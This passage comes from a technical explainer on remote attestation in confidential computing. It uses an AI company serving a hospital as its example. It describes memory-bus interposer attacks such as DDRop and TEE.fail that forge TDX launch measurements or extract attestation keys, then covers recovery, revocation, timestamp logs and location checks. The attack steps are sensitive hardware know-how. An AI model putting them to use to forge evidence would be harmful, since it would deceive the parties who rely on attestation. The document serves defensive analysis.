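The company starts a rogue VM that contains a doctored Medsign. It arranges beforehand for the new page to hold old ciphertext that decrypts, under the rogue VM's key, to entries the company chose. The interposer drops the writes that the module sends to clear the page, so those entries survive and the processor uses them. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time. The rogue VM can now map its memory to any physical address, including the one where the TDX module records the VM's launch measurement. The VM overwrites that record with the measurement of the audited Medsign.

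When the rogue VM requests a report, the TDX module returns one containing the false measurement. The rest of Intel's chain works as designed, so the Quoting Enclave signs a quote with its genuine attestation key, which is certified with the genuine PCK. The company has stolen no key, and the machine's firmware is current. The hospital receives a validly signed quote from a genuine machine, but the measurement in it describes a program that the machine is not running.

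#### Two integrity modes

The same access lets an attacker interfere with other people's VMs, depending on how the owner has set up TDX. Under the default setting, logical integrity, the attacker can corrupt the record of another VM's debug setting and read that VM's memory. Each try has a 50 per cent chance of success, as in RMPocalypse.

TDX also has a cryptographic integrity mode, which detects tampering from outside the VM. Intel recommended that mode in 2025 as added protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers demonstrated memory theft and the switch to debug mode only in the default mode. Forging the measurement works in both modes because the rogue VM alters records encrypted under its own key.

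The stronger mode helps ordinary cloud customers because it keeps the operator out of their VMs. It does little for the hospital, because the company is attacking with its own VM.

DDRop also affects SGX on servers and AMD's SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester and colleagues report interference with protected VMs on AMD machines but describe forged evidence only for TDX. Intel had already thanked two engineers at Fortanix, a security company, in 2025 for describing a potential attack of this kind, which would need an interposer able to replay old data.

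### The attacks compared

| Attack | Platform | Parts | What the attacker does | Main result | Where the attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitching, 2021 | AMD SEV, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | – | Disturbs the power supply | Attestation keys for any firmware version | Any computer |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Alters the module's stated size | False measurement; AMD has issued a fix | The altered machine |
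| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Listens to the bus | SGX attestation key | Any computer |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses after boot | SGX memory in plaintext; false measurement on AMD | Any computer with keys from SGX; the altered machine on AMD |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens to the bus | Intel's PCK; workload signing keys on AMD | Any computer |
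| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | $159 | Drops writes | False measurement on TDX | The altered machine |

The last column matters less for signing keys than it might seem. A doctored Medsign on an altered machine can obtain genuine evidence for its *pk* and then print *sk*. The company can then remove the interposer and sign readings on a laptop for as long as the hospital accepts the key. It needs the altered machine again only when the hospital sends a new challenge.

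If the service requested hardware evidence for every reading instead of using a workload key, the company would have to keep the altered machine running to produce each false one. This would hinder DDRop but not an attacker with a stolen PCK, who can forge a new quote for each reading.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD both say their products do not promise protection against these attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepts that TEE.fail compromises encrypted data but plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD gives the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to respond to Battering RAM. Intel assigned no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a flaw, to WireTap or Battering RAM. It notes that it said in 2021 that its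 server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access.

The vendors' position has some merit. They documented the limit years before the attacks, and guards and locked cages can provide the protection that the encryption lacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker who cannot reach the machine cannot install an interposer, so a well-guarded data centre resists these attacks better than other places do. Intel tells relying parties to find out how the owner of a platform physically protects it.

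The researchers reply that customers want protection from the server's owner. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". They list three ways someone might get the brief access that DDRop needs: an insider such as a technician or contractor, tampering with equipment before delivery, and legal compulsion. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) similarly describes the purpose of TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the data is safe only while the operator guards the machine honestly.

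AMD excludes physical attacks from its threat model but has fixed some of them. It assigned BadRAM a CVE number and released a fix. In December 2025 it patched a secure processor flaw that requires physical access to exploit, describing the patch as defence in depth against something outside the threat model. It has not fixed Battering RAM or TEE.fail. AMD seems to fix what it can in firmware and cite the threat model for the rest. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the threat model a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

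Both sides describe the same hardware accurately but disagree about which attackers the customer should worry about. A large cloud provider that wanted to spy on a customer could do so with less effort through the hypervisor, on thousands of machines at once and without sending anyone into the building. Blocking that route is valuable, even if a technician with an interposer remains a threat. The argument is much weaker when the potential attacker owns a single server and has a strong motive to open it.

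### When the model's developer owns the server

The hospital's potential attacker is the AI company. If the company runs Medsign in its own building, it already has physical access to the server and doesn't need to bribe a technician or intercept a delivery. It can spend weeks on the attack and try again if it ruins a few memory modules. It also doesn't need to hide the attack. A slower memory bus might alert a data centre's owner to TEE.fail, but here the owner would have installed the attack equipment, and the hospital checks the evidence remotely.

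The company also chooses the hardware, so if the hospital accepts any genuine, fully patched chip, the company can attack whichever is cheapest, such as one in an old DDR4 server that never handles a scan. It needs to succeed only once, because one extracted PCK lets it forge evidence for all 500 of its servers, or for servers that do not exist.

Blockchain networks are the closest precedent. Many let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues see a mismatch between this use and server TEEs, which are designed to rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. Some networks had argued that physical attacks happen only in laboratories with expensive equipment, and the sub-$1,000 interposers were built partly to rebut that claim. WireTap recommends that such networks stop admitting arbitrary operators on attestation alone and also require permission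 to join. An AI company that attests to its own honesty from servers in its own building is in the same position as those operators, but has more money to spend on an attack.

Intel suggests that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. This helps a customer who trusts the owner to guard its servers and wants to be sure of reaching one of them. If the customer suspects the owner, the same proof only confirms that the suspected attacker has physical access to the server.

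The evidence is stronger when the company rents its servers and cannot open them, as in the example of the start-up on AWS. To use an interposer, the company would have to corrupt someone at the provider or have the hardware tampered with before it reached the provider. But a stolen PCK can be used anywhere, so the hospital gains this protection only if it accepts evidence from the provider's machines alone and rejects other genuine Intel chips, including any the company bought.

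## Recovering trust after a compromise

Whether the hospital can trust Medsign again after a theft or a break-in depends on what the attacker got.

| What leaked or broke | Repair | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| One workload key, *sk* | Medsign generates a new key, and recipients reject the old *pk* | The company and every recipient |
| One platform's attestation or certification key | The vendor revokes the certificate, and an update or reset gives the machine a new key | The vendor, the operator and every verifier |
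| A firmware version | The vendor releases a fix, and verifiers refuse the old version | The vendor, the operator and every verifier |
| A root secret in the chip's fuses | None for that chip | Every verifier has to reject it, and the operator has to replace it |

Recovering from a firmware flaw also requires replacing the keys it could have exposed. If the company patches the flaw but Medsign then unseals its old *sk*, a thief who copied *sk* before the patch can keep signing. The hospital should therefore require a *pk* that Medsign generated after the patch, with evidence from the patched machine.

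### Intel's TCB recovery

Intel calls its process for retiring flawed firmware TCB recovery, and aims to carry it out twice a year:

1. Intel discloses the flaw and releases a fix.
2. The operator installs the fix and, if necessary, restarts the machine.
3. If the fix changed part of the BIOS, the operator registers the machine with Intel again.
4. If the fix changed the microcode or BIOS, the operator fetches a new PCK certificate that lists the new versions.
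5. Intel publishes new verification data, which verifiers use to rate machines. A machine without the fix now counts as out of date.

How disruptive recovery is depends on which part was at fault. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, an operator with a suitable hypervisor can replace the TDX module while the machine is running. For some SGX microcode fixes, the operator has to shut down every enclave first. Other fixes need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. If Medsign keeps running during a TDX update, the old *sk* stays in memory, so the hospital has to ask for a new key.

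Step 5 can take a year to reach a verifier. Intel publishes the new data when it discloses the flaw, but only verifiers who request the "early" version receive it. The "standard" version follows 12 months later and is the default, as Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. For example, Intel disclosed memory errors in the TDX module on 10 February 2026, and the standard data will require the fix from 10 February 2027. A verifier who downloads the old data the day before can use it for another 30 days, so an unpatched machine could pass until 11 March 2027, 13 months after disclosure.

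Intel allows this grace period because refusing old versions at once could lock out a large share of a service's users. New verification data can also be wrong. In the recovery that began in May 2025, Intel required a BIOS update for some machines that needed only a simpler microcode update, and it did not plan to correct the data until August.

But waiting to reject unpatched computers can expose secrets. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes PowerDVD, a video player that used SGX to protect Blu-ray discs from copying. Its maker accepted unpatched computers because few customers would install a BIOS update. Researchers used such computers to reverse-engineer the protected program and document its copy-protection algorithm.

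The hospital should request the early data and set its own grace period. A policy for Intel's attestation service can check a machine's status, the date of its TCB version and the list of published flaws that affect it. Before version 1.24, however, Intel's verification library could omit TDX module flaws from that list. Even the early data can lag behind a fix. Intel released microcode for one flaw in Xeon 6 processors while the TCB recovery was still planned, so a verifier relying on Intel's ratings could not yet require the update.

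Intel eventually stops servicing old processors. Starting with the first TCB recovery after a product's servicing period ends, Intel no longer gives that product a positive attestation result.

### AMD's version increase

AMD's recovery relies on the VCEK changing with the firmware version:

1. AMD releases firmware with a higher security version number.
2. The operator installs it, provisionally if it wants to be able to roll back.
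3. The operator commits to the new version, and the secure processor signs evidence with the VCEK for that version.
4. The verifier fetches the matching certificate from AMD's key service.
5. The verifier raises its minimum version and refuses evidence signed with an older VCEK.

A stolen copy of the old VCEK still works until the fifth step. Verifiers take their minimum versions from AMD's security bulletins, so the delay depends on how closely each verifier follows them. The fix itself can also take a long time. AMD released its fix for RMPocalypse about eight months after the researchers reported the flaw, and until then verifiers had no safe version to require.

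### After a PCK leaks

If Intel knows which PCK has leaked, it can add that key's certificate to its revocation list. It did so after the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers built a bot that forged quotes with a genuine key. The attack became public on 28 October 2025, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and Intel told verifiers to download the list again after 9 November, 12 days later. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the forgeries.

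Revocation blocks the stolen key, but the machine still needs a new one. A microcode update can provide it, because the update changes the PCK. An SGX Factory Reset, which is a BIOS option, can also provide it by making the machine generate new platform keys. The operator then has to register the machine with Intel again, and data sealed under the old keys becomes unreadable, including a sealed *sk*. Neither method helps if the thief can attack the machine again.

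Even after a reset, a thief could keep using the old key and its PCK certificate until Intel revoked the certificate or verifiers refused its TCB version. PCK certificates last about seven years.

Buyers of second-hand processors are particularly exposed to this problem, because a previous owner could extract the PCK and use it months or years after selling the chip. A customer, Elod, pointed this out in the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* and asked which recovery methods Intel supports, and whether a physical audit followed by locking up the machine would be enough. The post had no replies as of November 2025. Locking up the machine is not enough on its own, because a thief who has the key no longer needs the machine. It might work to reset the machine, lock it up and revoke all its earlier certificates, but Intel would have to agree to revoke certificates on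 suspicion alone.

### When the root secret leaks

Nobody can replace a secret in a chip's fuses, because blowing a fuse permanently changes the circuit. PT SWARM's *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes this for Intel's security fuses. If an attacker steals an AMD chip's root seed, a verifier can only reject that chip or its whole generation.

On Intel's servers, a reset is a partial remedy because it can replace the random platform keys that PCKs come from. But the fuse secret protects the stored copies of those keys, so a thief with that secret and a copy of the server's flash memory could presumably decrypt the new keys too.

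### Thefts that nobody reports

Revocation depends on someone discovering the theft. Copying a key leaves the original working and the vendor's records unchanged. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of an attestation key to report it, but a verifier may have no reason to suspect it. TEE.fail made its attack public, and its forged quote contained nonsensical measurements. A real thief would forge quotes with the audited Medsign's measurement and tell no one. The company that owns the server is best placed to notice a theft, but it would have the most reason to hide one it committed itself.

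Xu and colleagues, whose TeeDAO system shares secrets among different kinds of TEE, assume that flaws eventually become known through vendors' announcements. That assumption is reasonable for a flaw in a widely studied processor, but not for the theft of one key. Routinely rotating *sk* does not help against a stolen PCK.

A public log of workload keys and their evidence would expose some thefts if recipients accepted only logged keys. An operator could then check the log for keys listed under its chips that it had not created. This relies on the operator to report those keys, which a dishonest operator would not do.

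### Old signatures

After a stolen key is withdrawn, people still have to decide which of the signatures already made with it to trust. Suppose a thief copies *sk* on 3 March and uses it on 20 March to sign a forged reading dated 12 January. The company discovers the theft on 2 April and withdraws the key. An insurer then has to decide which of January's readings to believe.

The insurer cannot use the signatures to tell the forged reading from the genuine ones, because the thief signed it with the same key and backdated it to before 3 March. Rejecting every reading signed with that key would discard thousands of genuine ones, but accepting all those dated before 3 March would let the forgery through.

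A public log run by somebody else can supply an independent date:

1. When Medsign signs a reading, it sends H(*m* ‖ *s*) to the log.
2. At the end of the day, the log's operator combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the root with a signed date.
3. Medsign stores the hashes that connect its reading to the root.
4. The insurer recomputes the root from the reading and those hashes. If it matches the published root, the signature existed on that date.

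Investigators may not know the exact day of the theft. Suppose they can establish only that the key was still safe on 15 February. The insurer can then sort the readings like this:

| Reading | Date written on it | Date in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 January | 12 January | Signed while the key was safe |
| B | 12 January | 20 March | Possibly backdated, so the insurer should reject it |
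| C | 25 February | 25 February | Could be genuine or forged |
| D | 12 January | None | Could be genuine or forged |

Reading C is in doubt even though the theft happened on 3 March, because the investigators cannot rule out an earlier theft. If Medsign was supposed to log every reading, the insurer has good reason to reject reading D.

The log's operator could backdate entries, so hospitals and other outsiders should keep copies of each day's root. A later change to an old entry would produce a root that does not match their copies.

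A company that already has *sk* by 12 January could also log two readings of scan 4471 that day, one with a fracture and one without, and later produce whichever suits it. If each entry also contained a hash of the hospital's random value *r*, the hospital could spot two entries for one request.

The service should also log the evidence for *pk*, with the vendor's certificates and revocation lists from that day. If the PCK leaks later, the insurer can still rely on the older evidence. Dates are less useful when the problem is a firmware flaw. RMPocalypse existed before anybody published it, so an early log entry would not rule out that someone had already exploited the flaw.

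### Evidence of where the machine is

A stolen PCK works on any computer, so some proposals add evidence of where a machine is or who controls it. *Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines a TDX quote with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The TPM can be a physical chip or a virtual one supplied by the host. Both quotes contain hashes of the VM's firmware, kernel and software. The verifier checks that the hashes match and that the TPM's certificate comes from the provider. If a customer rents a whole physical server, DCEA also measures the hypervisor.

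The cloud provider is the new party to trust. *Proof of Cloud* argues that a provider would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is plausible for a provider that rents a server to an X-ray company, but less so if a government orders the provider to cooperate.

*TEE Anchor* gives times of about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 milliseconds for one from a virtual TPM. The prototype runs on TDX machines in Google's cloud. The method doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, whose evidence has a launch measurement but no registers for measuring software that starts later.

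Someone with a stolen PCK can forge a TDX quote containing any hashes they like. They still need a matching TPM quote from the provider's data centre, but they might get one by renting a machine there and running the audited program on it. The verifier could prevent this by also checking the PCK's chip against a list of the provider's chips.

*TEE Anchor* provides such a list without using a TPM. An organisation issues a certificate for the permanent identifier of each processor it manages. The verifier checks the ordinary evidence, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organisation's certificate. The design uses this identifier because attestation keys change with every TCB update. It works with Intel, AMD and Arm TEEs, though the Arm tests used an emulator. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, or 36 per cent of the ordinary verification time. On SGX it took 5.5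 milliseconds, but only 4.5 per cent of the ordinary verification time, because a remote service did the ordinary verification.

A PCK stolen from the company's own server fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties it to a chip that is not on the list. The attacker needs a key from a listed machine, which they could get by bribing a technician or, as in Elod's example, by copying the key before the organisation buys the chip. *TEE Anchor* leaves the organisation to handle both cases and suggests a factory reset when installing a machine. The organisation also has its own revocation list, so it can withdraw a machine without waiting for the chip vendor.

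The hospital has to trust the organisation's guards and purchasing, so the certificate is useful only if it comes from someone other than the AI company, such as the cloud provider that rents the company its servers.

*TEE Anchor* could also reduce diversion attacks on attested TLS, because it specifies which chip identifiers clients should accept. The claim that it also mitigates relay attacks is weaker, because it depends on private keys leaking only through physical attacks. Program bugs, side channels and poor random numbers can expose them too.

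Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. *TEE Anchor* criticises the registry as burdensome, since members may have to inspect machines in person and a majority must approve each addition. For a hospital that distrusts the server's owner, those independent inspections are the registry's main advantage.

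### Signatures from two vendors' chips

The hospital could require two signatures on each reading, one from a copy of Medsign on an Intel machine and one from a copy on an AMD machine. Each copy would read the scan with the same model and sign its own result. An attacker with a stolen PCK could forge the Intel signature, but would still need either AMD evidence for a false key or the AMD machine's *sk* to forge the other.

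For full protection, both machines have to run the model, which roughly doubles the amount of computation. Xu and colleagues report that TeeDAO adds less than 10 per cent overhead for most joint computations and up to 18 per cent for machine learning, but this is relative to ordinary multi-party computation, in which several machines already work together on secret shares. Their figures don't measure the overhead of adding a second machine to a service that now uses one.

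Using two vendors helps little if one company controls both machines. That company could put an interposer in the Intel server to extract the PCK and another in the AMD server to extract *sk*. The same administrators have access to both servers, and a bug in Medsign's code may affect both servers.

If each of the two machines has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised over a year, and the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If their common owner also has a 1 per cent chance of becoming dishonest and opening both, that figure rises to about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher, even though the chips come from different vendors.

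The machines should therefore belong to different operators, such as the AI company and the testing laboratory. The hospital then has to trust the two not to collude. Either operator can also block a reading by refusing to sign.

### Memory encryption with freshness

Processors could counter interposer attacks more directly by encrypting memory with freshness, which would change the ciphertext at every write and detect old data. This would stop both TEE.fail and DDRop.

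Intel (2026) confirms that neither of its two memory modes prevents a physical attacker from replaying old data. The stronger mode stores a 28-bit authentication code with each 64-byte line of memory. The code depends on the encrypted data, its address and the key, but not on when the processor wrote the line, so the check passes if an attacker restores an old line together with its old code.

A processor could keep a counter for each line of memory, increase it at every write, and use it in both the encryption and the authentication code. The ciphertext would then change with every write, and an old copy of a line would not match the current counter. But the counters also have to be stored in memory, because too many are needed to fit on the chip. A second layer of counters would protect the first, and so on up to a single counter inside the processor.

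For 1 terabyte of memory, this design needs about 17 billion counters in the first layer, which would take up 128 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. If each counter protected a group of eight in the layer below, the tree would have about 12 layers, and the processor might have to check several of them for one read.

SGX on personal computers used a changing value for every write, but *TEE Anchor* says Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Intel's 2026 paper gives no performance figure for full replay protection on servers, but it describes the drawbacks of weaker measures. Authentication codes take up space that would otherwise hold error-correction data, which makes memory less reliable. Software can also mix changing random data into its secrets, but this requires more storage and does not stop replay.

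Freshness adds no new party to trust beyond the chip vendor. An attacker could no longer use an interposer to match ciphertexts or restore old data, and would have to find a firmware flaw or a side channel, or disturb the processor itself. But freshness requires new hardware, and verifiers would have to refuse the processors now in use, because otherwise a company could keep one old server and extract its PCK.
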